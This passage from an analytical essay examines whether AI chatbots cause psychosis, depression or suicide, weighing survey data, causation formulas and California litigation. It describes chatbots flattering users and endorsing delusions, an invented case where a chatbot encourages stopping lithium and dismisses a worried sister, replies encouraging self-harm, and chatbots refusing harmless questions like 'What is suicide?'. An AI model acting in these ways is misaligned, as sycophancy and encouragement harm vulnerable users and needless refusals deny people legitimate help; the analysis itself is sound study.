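*Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no link between depressive symptoms and how often students used AI. Students who used it for companionship had slightly more symptoms, as the plaintiffs' theory would predict. But the link was a little stronger for students who used it for writing or programming, which an overly affectionate chatbot would not easily explain.

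For psychosis, the closest thing to a population study is a survey of 952 Americans aged 18 to 25. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, asked about early warning signs such as odd beliefs and fleeting hallucinations. Chatbot users scored about the same as people who had never used one, though only 106 people were in the latter group. Among users, 22.0 percent of those with high scores used chatbots several times a day, compared with 9.9 percent of the rest. Heavy use might bring on symptoms, or people with symptoms might turn to chatbots for support. High scores were most closely associated with using AI for emotional support, which is consistent with either explanation.

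Following the same people over time can help separate the two. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being at the end. But heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those who did reported lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. This effect was tiny, with users who started one standard deviation above average in intensity ending up only 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being through continued use.

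This is weaker evidence of cause than the year-long design suggests. Zhang and colleagues measured later use, time with other people and well-being all in the second survey, so unhappy users may have withdrawn from their friends first and talked to the app more as a result. Nearly two-thirds of the original group had dropped out by then, and they may have included the worst affected users. Everyone was using the app at the start, so the study also had no comparison with non-users.

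The study with the strongest design found evidence of benefit. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a trial at several universities that randomly assigned students to use a wellness app called Flourish or go without it. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but faster among students with the app. But Flourish was designed to improve well-being, so the trial is a poor guide to how ChatGPT or Character.AI affects a user in crisis. Aarhus University reports that some of the Danish psychiatric patients also seemed to benefit from ordinary chatbots, which they used to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

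Researchers could also look for changes over time. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update cut unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65 percent. If bad replies cause delusions, new cases among ChatGPT users should have fallen afterward. Nobody appears to have checked this against hospital admissions. OpenAI could have recalculated its 0.07 percent estimate, but *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which the company published four months after the update, gave no new figure.

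### Deaths that would happen anyway

That February update did give a new total of more than 900 million weekly users. Suppose they die by suicide at a rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, close to the world average. The number of deaths each year would be

900,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 81,000

even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Many of these people would have told it about their despair. If one bereaved family in a thousand sued, there would be 81 lawsuits, more than twice the number now in the San Francisco proceeding, and every one of the families could be describing the conversations truthfully. The real rate among users may be higher or lower than the world average, because users differ from other people in age, income and health.

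If ChatGPT raised the rate by 1 percent, it would cause about 810 additional deaths a year, more than enough to justify urgent changes to the product. But the total would be 81,810 deaths, so the average probability that ChatGPT caused any one of them would be 810 ÷ 81,810, or about 1 percent. A regulator could be right to act on such a risk even though the death in almost every individual lawsuit would have had another cause.

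OpenAI's count of users who show signs of suicidal planning is far larger than the number who would die by suicide under the same assumptions. If 0.15 percent of 900 million users showed such signs in a given week, that would be 1.35 million people, compared with about 1,560 suicides.

No study could detect an increase in suicide risk as small as 1 percent. By a standard calculation, researchers would have to follow about 1.75 billion users and as many non-users for a year to have an 80 percent chance of finding it. To find a doubling of the risk, they would need about 270,000 people in each group. A study that size is large but feasible, so epidemiologists could fairly soon confirm or rule out a big effect on suicide, though they may never be able to tell whether there is a small one.

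### Why some courts want the risk to double

Relative risk (RR), the measure used in the breast-implant studies, can be turned into a probability of causation. Take two groups of the same size, and suppose that 100 people in the unexposed group fall ill. In the exposed group, 100 × RR will fall ill, of whom 100 × (RR − 1) are extra. Dividing the extra cases by all the cases in the exposed group gives

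probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR.

| Relative risk | Cases among the exposed for every 100 expected | Probability that the exposure caused a given case |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 101 | 1% |
| 1.24 | 124 | 19% |
| 2 | 200 | 50% |
| 3 | 300 | 67% |

The second row uses the gap in depression that Perlis and colleagues found, 32.0 percent against 25.9 percent. Even if AI caused the whole gap, about four in five depressed daily users would have been depressed anyway.

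In a civil case, the plaintiff has to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. The probability that it did passes 50 percent only when the relative risk passes 2, so some courts look for a doubling of the risk. The Ninth Circuit did so when *Daubert* returned to it, asking whether the morning-sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. It was applying California injury law, but its reading of that law does not bind California's state courts. Other courts treat a doubling as helpful but not essential.

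The threshold concerns specific causation. If researchers reliably measured a relative risk of 1.2 and ruled out other explanations, that would be enough to show that chatbots can cause the harm in some people.

Plaintiffs have a good objection to applying the formula to everyone, because an average can hide a vulnerable group. Suppose all 810 additional deaths occurred in a small group of users in which 405 people would have died anyway. Deaths in that group would triple, and the probability of causation there would be 67 percent, although the average for all users would still be 1 percent. A plaintiff making this argument would need evidence, apart from the death itself, that the person who died belonged to such a group. People in a first psychotic episode are a plausible candidate, but neither the Vanderbilt search nor the survey of young adults measured how much chatbots raise their risk.

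Benefits can also hide harm. If ChatGPT caused 810 suicides in a year and prevented 1,620, total deaths would fall and the relative risk would be 0.99. The formula would then give a negative answer even for the families of the 810 people whose suicides ChatGPT had caused.

The formula also doesn't work well for illness that a product brings forward. If 100 people would all develop psychosis within ten years, and a chatbot makes half of them ill two years early, the count at the end of the decade is still 100, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives zero. But 50 people have lost two years of health, perhaps the years in which they would have finished college. This matters especially for psychosis, because the companies will probably argue that the plaintiff was already becoming ill.

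### The Bradford Hill considerations

In 1965 Austin Bradford Hill, co-author of the early smoking studies, listed nine things to consider before concluding that one thing causes another. He didn't intend them as a scorecard. He also assumed that researchers had already found a clear association, which nobody has yet done for chatbots and psychosis, so the table mainly shows where evidence is missing. It covers delusions, which researchers have studied more than the other alleged harms.

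| Consideration | Evidence on chatbots and delusions | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Strength: is the increase in risk large? | No study compares new illness in users and non-users | Unknown |
| Consistency: do different studies agree? | Doctors in several countries describe similar cases, but some collections may share patients | Weak |
| Specificity: does the exposure lead to one distinctive illness? | Grandiose beliefs and beliefs about conscious AI recur, but mania and drugs also produce grandiose beliefs | Weak |
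| Temporality: did the exposure come first? | It did in some cases, but many patients were already ill | Weak |
| Gradient: does more exposure bring more illness? | Young adults with warning signs use chatbots more often, perhaps because of the signs | Weak |
| Plausibility: is there a believable mechanism? | Chatbots endorse delusions in tests, and flattery makes people surer of themselves | Supported |
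| Coherence: does the idea fit what is known about the illness and its trends? | Nobody has shown whether psychosis became more common as chatbots spread | Unknown |
| Experiment: does changing the exposure change the outcome? | Experiments on people changed attitudes, not illness | Weak |
| Analogy: do similar exposures cause similar harm? | People can acquire delusions from someone close to them, a condition called *folie à deux* | Supported |

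Temporality, meaning that the cause comes before the effect, is the only one of the nine criteria that a cause must satisfy. Morrin and colleagues suspected a first mental illness in 44.9 percent of their 185 accounts, but relied on unverified written answers. Bergson and colleagues thought a chatbot had triggered illness in a previously healthy person in only three of their 28 cases. The evidence on timing is better for the claim that chatbots worsen an existing illness, since the illness should then come before the chatbot use.

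The surveys do not show a clear rise in symptoms with heavier use either. Perlis and colleagues found that daily users scored 1.08 points higher than non-users on a 27-point depression scale, while people who used AI several times a day scored only 0.86 points higher than non-users. This difference could easily be due to chance, but if heavy use had a strong effect, the heaviest users should have scored higher than the daily users.

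Plausibility and analogy are the easiest considerations to satisfy. Leaking silicone also seemed likely to provoke the immune system, until the studies found no large increase in disease. The case that chatbots cause harm is stronger than the case against implants was at that stage, because researchers can watch chatbots agree with a delusion. For suicide, the logged replies that encouraged self-harm are a similarly believable mechanism, but the other gaps in the evidence are at least as large as they are for delusions.

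### Whether courts should wait

Defendants can point to the breast-implant settlement, which the companies agreed to shortly before the main studies began to appear and could not fully undo afterward. They can argue that no one could separate the 810 from the 81,000 by collecting tragic cases, and that juries will be tempted to try. Companies that fear lawsuits may also make their chatbots less useful to people in distress. Zuromski and colleagues cite a study in which only 4 percent of chatbots' replies to questions about suicide contained evidence-based prevention advice, perhaps because developers had made the chatbots too cautious. They also review research in which chatbots refused to answer harmless questions such as "What is suicide?"

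Plaintiffs can reply that waiting for population data rewards a company for not investigating whether its product causes harm, as it would have rewarded the implant manufacturers. A chatbot can change several times in a year, so a five-year study might report on a model that is no longer available. Meanwhile, legal deadlines pass and families lose access to accounts and devices.

The companies also hold part of the data needed to determine whether chatbots cause these harms. OpenAI can see how long people talk to ChatGPT, which model they use and what it writes, but not who is later hospitalized. Doctors treat those patients but seldom see their conversations. A study that could answer the question would have to link the two sets of records, with privacy safeguards, and injured people cannot do that themselves.

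The case for waiting for population data is strongest for the claim that chatbots make healthy people psychotic. Psychosis often begins in young adults for no obvious reason, so only a comparison can show whether it now begins more often. The case is much weaker when the alleged harm comes from a particular act, such as advising a teenager not to leave a sign that might have led someone to stop him. It is clear without a survey of 900 million users how that advice could contribute to a death, though the family must still prove that it did. If a company has the records for a useful study and won't analyze or share them, a judge should give little weight to its complaint that no study exists, but the company's refusal would not be evidence that chatbots cause psychosis.

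Starting in July 2027, section 22603 of California's Business and Professions Code will require companies that run companion chatbots to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The reports must also describe the companies' procedures for responding to suicidal users, but may not include personal information about anyone. The reports go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), and the office will publish the data.

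The law doesn't require companies to report how many users they have, how many people received the referrals, or what happened to those people. If a company's count of referrals doubled, it might have twice as many suicidal users, twice as many users of every kind, or better detection. The count also won't show whether the referrals worked. Zuromski and colleagues describe a small set of interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis, none of whom said they had gone on to use a crisis line.

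## Expert opinion on what caused one person's illness or death

Even a large population study would not show why one particular person fell ill. Juries usually hear a doctor's opinion on that question, and in the chatbot cases the doctor will often be a forensic psychiatrist, who examines people for courts instead of treating them. In a discussion with Frances and colleagues, Joe Simpson, a forensic psychiatrist, compared the problem to the long debate over whether cannabis brings on psychosis or people who are becoming psychotic use more cannabis.

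### Ruling causes in and out

The usual method is differential etiology, which Peter Engilis's expert failed to carry out properly in the Roundup case. An expert using this method first confirms what illness the person has, because a wrong diagnosis makes the rest useless. The expert then lists every possible cause of that illness, which lawyers call "ruling in," and uses the person's history to eliminate the causes that don't fit, giving a reason for each. Finally, the expert has to explain why the remaining cause is more likely than an unknown one.

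In differential etiology, a cause belongs on the expert's list only if other evidence shows that it can produce the illness. Suppose an expert lists a new phone among the possible causes of a man's psychosis, then rules out drugs, brain disease and family history. The phone would be the only cause left even if phones can't cause psychosis. Differential etiology therefore can't establish general causation, meaning that something is capable of causing the illness.

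Unknown causes are a particular problem with psychosis. If doctors could find a cause in, say, 40 of every 100 new patients, an expert who ruled out all the known causes would have shown that the plaintiff resembles the other 60, and people like them fell ill long before chatbots existed. Most of the silica doctors never tried to exclude other causes, but even a chatbot expert who excluded every cause she could think of could still fail to show that the chatbot was responsible.

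### An invented plaintiff

Daniel is an invented plaintiff who combines features of several published cases and complaints. He is 34, has bipolar disorder and has been well on lithium for four years. He stops taking it in March. In early April he starts sleeping three or four hours a night, and at about the same time he tells ChatGPT he has found a pattern that predicts earthquakes. For five weeks ChatGPT calls his idea groundbreaking. In mid-May the police take him to a hospital, where doctors diagnose mania with psychosis. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports a real suit in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking.

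| Possible cause | Records that would make it more likely | Records that would make it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| A relapse that was coming anyway | Earlier episodes at similar intervals or in the same season | Long stable periods, including some without medication |
| Stopping lithium | No pharmacy refill after February; no lithium in his blood on admission | Regular refills and a normal blood level |
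| Lost sleep | Phone or watch data showing short nights before the long chats | Normal sleep until the chats began running past midnight |
| Drugs or a new medicine | A positive drug screen; a recent prescription for an antidepressant or steroid | A negative screen on admission and no new prescriptions |
| Physical illness | Abnormal thyroid tests or signs of brain disease | Normal results |
| Stress | A dismissal letter or divorce papers from before April | The same papers, dated after he became ill |
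| The chatbot | A log in which he doubts his idea and ChatGPT talks him back into it | Texts to his sister that contain the whole delusion before he mentioned it to ChatGPT |

The dates when the symptoms and the heavy chatbot use began matter most. Suppose Daniel texted his sister on April 2 that he no longer needed sleep and had "cracked" earthquakes, and his log shows only brief chats about recipes until April 10. Heavy chatbot use can't have started that episode, although it may have made it worse. His case would be stronger if his chats grew from twenty minutes a day to six hours while his watch still recorded normal sleep. Even then, mania could have caused the longer chats, because it can begin with a burst of energy and talk.

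Some records could support Daniel's claim by showing that ChatGPT contributed to a rival cause. If he asked ChatGPT in March whether he still needed lithium and it encouraged him to stop, the missed refills would help his case. Shah and Morrin's patient cited ChatGPT's advice when he refused an antipsychotic. Daniel's lost sleep might also help his case if a log showed ChatGPT offering another round of calculations at 3 a.m. after he said he was going to bed.

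Ruling out causes one by one doesn't work when several acted together. The expert can't rule out stopping lithium, because Daniel did stop it and mania often returns when people do, so she has to explain what the chatbot added. For example, if his sister begged him to see his psychiatrist on April 20 and ChatGPT told him that she didn't understand his work, the expert could say that stopping lithium probably began the episode and that the chatbot probably delayed his treatment. This is a smaller claim than "ChatGPT made him psychotic," but another doctor could check it against dated messages and appointments.

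### When there is more than one cause

California juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The state's standard jury instructions define a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. In most cases the judge adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. Daniel therefore doesn't have to prove that stopping lithium played no part in his illness, but he loses if he would have been just as ill, for just as long, without ChatGPT.

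In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the California Supreme Court relaxed the proof of causation required in asbestos cancer cases. Charles Rutherford, a shipyard sheet metal worker who also smoked, died of lung cancer after breathing asbestos from many companies' products. No test could show whose fibers had caused the tumor. The court held that a plaintiff must prove exposure to the defendant's product and, to a reasonable medical probability, that this exposure was a substantial factor in the total dose and so in the risk of cancer, but need not identify which fibers caused the disease. The jury had assigned Owens-Illinois 1.2 percent of the fault.

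The same rule fits chatbot cases poorly, though plaintiffs might want it because nobody can identify which of a thousand flattering replies did the damage. Everyone in *Rutherford* accepted that asbestos causes lung cancer and that each exposure adds to the dose, and nobody has shown either for chatbots and psychosis. Daniel's main difficulty is also different, because the other possible causes in his case are illness, lost sleep and missed medication. The rule would fit better if he had used three companies' chatbots and researchers had already shown that all of them could cause mania.

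Two other rules help plaintiffs who were already ill. One is that a defendant who injures a vulnerable person must pay for the whole injury it caused, even if a healthy person would have been unharmed. OpenAI could not escape liability by proving that most people would have dismissed ChatGPT's praise, but Daniel would still have to prove that the praise harmed him.

Under the other rule, Daniel can't recover for the bipolar disorder he already had, but he can recover for any worsening that ChatGPT caused. If he spent 30 days in the hospital and would have spent 10 without ChatGPT, he could claim for the extra 20 and any lasting effects. This claim is worth less than one that ChatGPT caused the whole illness, but it fits the clinical evidence better. The Vanderbilt raters thought chatbots had amplified existing symptoms far more often than they had started an illness in a healthy person.

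### Suicide and the chain of causation

If a person dies by suicide, the defendant can argue that the person's own decision was the real cause. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a negligent defendant is not liable if the person understood the act and could have chosen otherwise. The defendant can be liable if its negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to die by suicide. But a defendant who meant to cause serious distress can be liable even if the person could still choose, as long as the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the death.

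In the chatbot cases, this distinction could make it easier for a family to win if their son was deluded than if he was depressed but thinking coherently, even if the chatbot did more to encourage the depressed son's death. The distinction also requires an expert to say whether a dead person could have controlled an impulse, and psychiatry has no test for that.

Companies can also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that pastors had no legal duty to prevent the suicide of a young man they had counseled. Hospitals have such a duty toward their patients, but the court declined to extend it to counselors who were not therapists. The families can reply that they are suing over what a commercial product did to its user, and that helping someone plan a suicide is different from failing to prevent it.

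Joe Pierre, in the discussion with Frances and colleagues, points to *Commonwealth v. Carter*, in which a Massachusetts court convicted a young woman of involuntary manslaughter in 2017 for encouraging a friend to kill himself. It shows that a court can hold one person responsible for another's suicide because of words alone. But Carter was a person who knew what she was urging, and a Massachusetts criminal case does not bind a California judge in a civil suit.

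### What forensic tests can measure

Psychiatrists often disagree even about a diagnosis. In the field trials for DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, pairs of clinicians interviewed the same patients separately. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.56 for bipolar I disorder and only 0.28 for major depression. Structured interviews, in which the examiner asks fixed questions in a fixed order, usually improve agreement. They can help establish that Daniel had mania, but they cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of stopping lithium.

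Other tests check for exaggeration. An examiner may ask about symptoms that sound like madness but almost never occur in real patients, or about combinations of symptoms that real patients seldom report. The developers of the SIRS-2, a leading interview, reported that it caught about 80 percent of people who were faking and wrongly flagged about 2.5 percent of genuine patients. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 plaintiffs were faking, it would catch 80 of them and wrongly flag about 23 honest ones. If only 20 were faking, it would catch 16 and wrongly flag about 25, so most of those flagged would be telling the truth.

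Passing such a test also supports a claim only weakly. Daniel was manic, so he should pass, but he could still be mistaken about the cause. These tests also measure how a person answers on the day of the examination, perhaps two years after the illness, when he may have recovered.

After someone has died, experts can carry out a psychological autopsy, in which they collect medical, school and work records and interview relatives and friends to reconstruct the person's state of mind. In small studies, the resulting diagnoses of major mental illness agreed fairly well with those doctors had made while the person was alive. But nobody can calculate an error rate for opinions about what caused a suicide, because there is no known correct answer to compare them with. Relatives may also have searched the chats for an explanation before the interview, and a family that is suing has a stake in what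 the expert finds.

As a simple precaution, the expert could write down when the illness began, using only medical records and dated messages, before opening the chat log. James Ballard admitted in the silica hearings that knowing which dust a worker had breathed could sway his reading of an X-ray. A psychiatrist who has just read hundreds of pages of disturbing chats may be swayed at least as easily.

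### Experts in the social media cases

As of early December 2026, no chatbot injury suit appears to have reached a jury or led to a ruling on a causation expert. On December 1, KQED described the San Francisco families as still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. The nearest precedent is the litigation blaming social media for mental illness in young people. Judge Carolyn Kuhl is overseeing thousands of those cases in Los Angeles, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers is overseeing a federal multidistrict litigation (MDL).

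In September 2025 the social media companies asked Kuhl to exclude all eleven of the plaintiffs' experts on general causation. She allowed ten to testify (Bronstad, 2025, *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs’ Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*). The companies mainly argued that the experts could not separate harm from the apps' design from harm from other users' posts, for which Section 230 protects the companies from liability.

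Judge Kuhl ruled in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025) that an expert on general causation has to show only that a platform's design can cause harm, and need not show that posts cannot. The specific causation expert and the jury separate the effects of the design from those of the posts for a particular plaintiff. Kuhl gave the example of a worker who becomes too depressed to go out after losing her job during a divorce. Juries regularly decide how much of such distress the employer caused.

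Kuhl relied heavily on *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), in which a son blamed diesel exhaust for his father's lymphoma. No study had shown that diesel exhaust causes that cancer. The son's expert instead estimated that the father's exposure would cause between 2,864 and 3,875 extra cancers of all kinds per million people. Even the higher figure is an added risk of about 0.4 percent, far too little to double anyone's overall risk of cancer. The appeals court still held that the jury should hear the expert, quoting an earlier ruling that the first victims of a new hazard "should not be barred from having their day in court." It did not decide whether diesel exhaust had killed the father.

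The companies preferred *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), about a diabetes drug and heart failure. The plaintiffs' expert had based his opinion on one trial, although he admitted its result could be due to chance. He had not considered other human studies that found no link. The appeals court upheld the decision to exclude him.

An expert on chatbots and psychosis would fall somewhere between the experts in *Garner* and *Onglyza*. She would have tests of the actual product, case reports and experiments on flattery, all pointing in the same direction. But she would lack the estimate of added risk that the *Garner* expert had and the years of research on real users that the social media experts had. In California, an opinion that chatbots can worsen an existing psychosis has a fair chance of reaching a jury, but an opinion that they cause psychosis in healthy people would go further beyond the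 same evidence.

Kuhl also allowed an expert, Gary Goldfield, to group different harms together. He had reviewed combined analyses of many studies and applied Bradford Hill's nine considerations to a wide range of mental health problems at once. The companies cited a federal case over the painkiller acetaminophen, in which the judge excluded experts who had merged autism, attention-deficit disorder and other conditions. Kuhl replied that those plaintiffs had sued over two distinct disorders, whereas the plaintiffs before her alleged a wide range of emotional harm. This reasoning would help someone like Daniel less, because he alleges a specific illness, and evidence about loneliness or dependence should not be used as a substitute for evidence about mania.

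The federal judge was also fairly permissive. The companies had argued that the plaintiffs' experts ignored her rulings on which app features could support a claim, according to MLex's *Social media companies argue for excluding experts in US social media suit* (2025), but she admitted much of the testimony. Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026), a summary of an article by the firm's lawyers, criticizes her for leaving questions of reliability to the jury despite the 2023 amendment. In March 2026 she barred the companies from presenting expert testimony that social media isn't harmful to children, according to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026).

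### The verdicts

Kuhl's first trial concerned K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who said that using social media from childhood had addicted her and worsened her mental health problems. Snap and TikTok settled before it began, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants. The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days and found both companies negligent, according to Huamani and Ortutay's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. On Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, the jury answered yes to whether the company's negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) lists $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, of which Meta owed $2.1 million.

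The jury reached this verdict even though there were other serious possible causes. Meta blamed emotional and physical abuse in K.G.M.'s childhood, and a lawyer for YouTube said her medical records never mentioned addiction to the platform. Ranked Brief, an unsigned digest, reports both arguments and credits NBC News for the one about the records. The finding that each company's negligence was a substantial factor doesn't show how jurors weighed the abuse. They could have believed that the abuse caused most of the harm and still found against both companies.

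In June 2026 Kuhl denied a new trial and again rejected the Section 230 defense, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). K.G.M.'s lawyers say in The Lanier Law Firm's *Court Denies Motion to Overturn $6 Million Verdict* that she also rejected the companies' arguments on causation. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reported that Meta appealed in July, so a higher court could still disagree.

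In April, Kuhl refused to exclude evidence of other possible causes of plaintiffs' harm, including sexual assault, according to Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026). She was right to let juries hear it, because they can't judge causation without knowing the main alternatives. But some injured people will drop a good claim to avoid discussing an assault in public, and chatbot plaintiffs may have confided such things to the chatbot.

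Other results in 2026 are less useful as precedents for one person's illness. A New Mexico jury's verdict led to a $375 million penalty against Meta in a consumer protection case that did not depend on diagnosing any one child. The first federal test case, which a Kentucky school district brought over its costs, ended before trial in settlements totaling about $27 million, according to the Miami Herald's *Social media companies pay $27 million to settle Kentucky school district's lawsuit*. Bernard and Hendrix report that Meta also settled with state attorneys general in August.

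A verdict doesn't settle the science either. The jury in K.G.M.'s case had to decide only what was more likely than not for one woman. Juries in the breast-implant cases decided the same kind of question, and later studies contradicted several of their verdicts. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts have repeatedly said the premise behind the social media verdicts is wrong.

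### Weighing the evidence for one plaintiff

In a case like Daniel's, a court should usually give the most weight to psychiatric notes, pharmacy refills, sleep data and messages to relatives from before anyone thought of suing. These records show the order of events and weren't created to support a claim. Complete chat logs come next. They date from the same period and describe the exposure far better, but their information about Daniel is limited to what he chose to type. However, a log showing that ChatGPT told him to stop his lithium would matter more than a brief hospital note.

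An examination by a psychiatrist whom neither side chose deserves less weight than the chat log or the earlier records, because it comes later and depends partly on Daniel's memory. It is still useful for checking the diagnosis and asking him about records that don't fit his account. A hired expert who has none of this material can add little to what Daniel says, and neither can a company's expert who blames his bipolar disorder without reading the log.

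This order could penalize people who had no access to care. An uninsured person may have no psychiatric notes, while a richer plaintiff with the same illness has years of them. Kuhl raised a similar problem in October 2025, when a lawyer for the companies argued that only an expert could identify the medical cause of an injury. Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025) reports that she asked how the law could distinguish distressed people who saw a professional from those who didn't. She had noted in her September ruling that juries may award damages for emotional distress without expert testimony.

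That answer works for ordinary distress, which jurors know from their own lives. It works less well for mania, because jurors can't be expected to tell the effects of a chatbot from those of a drug or a missed prescription. A better answer is to rank records by when people made them and whether those people had a stake in the case. A sister's worried text from April 3 can date the start of an illness as well as a clinic note can. The chat log is also a record from before the lawsuit, and people without insurance can have one too.

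A court should not hold missing clinic notes against a man who was too frightened to see a doctor. An independent examination can help him if someone else pays for it. If he also lived alone and deleted his chats, he may be unable to prove a true claim.

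## Court procedures for testing claims early

Judges can check much about a claim long before any expert testifies. In the silica litigation, answers to a few questions on a sworn form showed that 12 doctors had diagnosed about 9,000 plaintiffs. Judges have several other ways to test claims early, which differ in what they reveal and what they cost.

| Tool | What it can catch | What it costs or misses |
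|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff fact sheet | Missing proof, duplicate claims, the same doctor behind many diagnoses | Hours of work for each plaintiff; misses a careful lie |
| Early questioning of diagnosing doctors | Diagnoses that the doctor disowns or made without an examination | Days of lawyers' and doctors' time |
| Lone Pine order | Claims that no expert will support | An expert report for each plaintiff; can end true claims that science cannot yet support |
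| Random audit | The rate of bad claims, overall or by law firm | Full investigation of each sampled claim; misses most of the individual bad ones |
| Court-appointed experts | Weak science on general causation | More than three years and almost $1 million for the breast-implant panel |
| Test trials | Weaknesses that appear only under cross-examination | Years of preparation; one result may not fit other cases |
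| Disclosure of funders and recruiters | Paid recruitment, lenders with a stake in treatment | Exposes plaintiffs' finances; does not show whether a claim is true |
| Sanctions | Filings that a lawyer knew or should have known were baseless | A second dispute about the lawyer's conduct |

Questioning doctors early works best when a few of them supplied the diagnoses for many plaintiffs, as George Martindale did for 3,617. There is little reason to question a hospital psychiatrist who treated one chatbot plaintiff, because her notes already record what she saw. A court could start with any clinician who has diagnosed several plaintiffs, or who saw one only after a lawyer made the appointment.

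Random audits suit large litigations. Suppose a court draws 60 claims at random from 2,000, investigates each one fully and finds that 12 lack basic proof. The court can then estimate that 20 percent of all the claims lack it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 12 to 32 percent. The percentages that defense lawyers quote don't support such an estimate, because they come from dismissed cases, which nobody chose at random.

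An audit deters weak filings only if failing it is expensive. Suppose an unsupported claim would earn a law firm $10,000 and the court audits one claim in ten. If a failed claim costs the firm only its fee, filing one is still worth $9,000 on average. To make filing a losing bet, the penalty for each failure would have to exceed

(0.9 × $10,000) ÷ 0.1 = $90,000.

Judge Jack's total penalty against the O'Quinn firm was $8,250. Few judges would fine a lawyer $90,000 over one missing record, and they would be right not to, since the record may be missing for an innocent reason. A better deterrent is to make a firm pay for a check of all its claims if too many of its sampled claims fail. The San Francisco court can check all 33 suits, so it doesn't need to sample.

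Judges use test trials, or bellwethers, to show both sides how juries value a type of claim. The results are a useful guide only if the chosen cases resemble the rest, which is hard to arrange for mental injuries. In Los Angeles, a plaintiffs' lawyer wanted to try the second and third social media test cases together, but Meta's lawyer objected that they were "fundamentally different cases," according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*.

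A settlement can also remove the chosen test cases. In the federal litigation over Depo-Provera, an injectable contraceptive, the women in the original test cases became eligible to settle. The defendants then picked three replacements, and the lawyers agreed to first address whether those women had sued too late. The answer will not help value claims that were filed on time. A judge could instead group the chatbot cases by the harm alleged, such as suicide, new delusions or a worsened illness, and draw one at random from each group.

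### Federal Rule 16.1

The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) adopted Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 16.1 in April 2025, and it took effect on December 1. The law firm K&L Gates (2026) calls it the first formal framework for multidistrict litigation (MDL), but also an "optional roadmap." Under the rule, the judge should hold an early conference with the lawyers and can order them to report beforehand on matters such as leadership, evidence, and how and when each side will share the facts behind its claims and defenses.

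Rule 16.1 uses "should" rather than "must," so a judge who never asks for proof does not violate it. Crowell's *FRCP 16.1 Now in Play for MDLs* (2025), another law firm's briefing, reports that many people involved in MDLs therefore doubt the rule will change much.

Rule 16.1 covers only federal MDLs. JCCP No. 5431 follows California's coordination rules, so the San Francisco judge may borrow from the federal rule but does not have to follow it. He would lose little by ignoring it, since the judge in the Depo-Provera cases ordered much stricter checks months before the rule took effect.

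### Proof of use and diagnosis in the Depo-Provera cases

Thousands of women say that Depo-Provera gave them meningiomas, tumors in the membranes around the brain. Judge Casey Rodgers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, who also ran the earplug litigation, oversees their federal suits against Pfizer. Five weeks after the MDL began, both sides asked for an order requiring every plaintiff to document her use of the drug and her tumor. Rodgers agreed in *Pretrial Order No. 17* (2025).

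The court then set out the details in *Pretrial Order No. 22* (2025). To prove use, a woman could submit up to five pages of prescription, pharmacy, insurance or medical records for each product, which had to show her name, a date and the drug. At this stage, a doctor's note based on her own word was enough to prove she had used Depo-Provera, but not to prove she had been diagnosed with a meningioma. She had to sign the form herself, under penalty of perjury.

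The records also had to date from about the time of the events, which kept out most paperwork created for a lawsuit. The one gap was that a healthcare provider's later sworn statement also counted as proof of diagnosis, and some of the silica doctors would have been willing to sign one.

BrownGreer, a company that administers claims, reviewed each submission. If something was missing, the woman who filed it had ten business days to fix it. If she didn't, BrownGreer told the judge, who ordered her to explain and could dismiss her case permanently if the failure was willful. Pfizer had three business days to challenge any submission that BrownGreer had marked complete.

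BrownGreer used an AI tool to help with the review. The court's *Case Management Order No. 4* (2025) reported that the tool had reached an "84% confidence level" by July 2025, but did not define the term. BrownGreer's staff still verified the results, which mattered because, if the term meant 84% accuracy, the tool would misjudge 160 of every 1,000 women.

Few cases were before Judge Rodgers because of deficient proof. *Case Management Order No. 9* (2025) records 48 of 1,929 in December 2025, and *Case Management Order No. 11* (2026) records 30 of 3,467 in March 2026. These counts include only the cases before her at the time, not all those that ever failed. More than 1,500 of the suits were also under three months old in March, so many of those women may not have had to submit their proof yet. The court's progress reports do not total the claims that women corrected or that Rodgers dismissed,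 so a failure rate can't be calculated from them.

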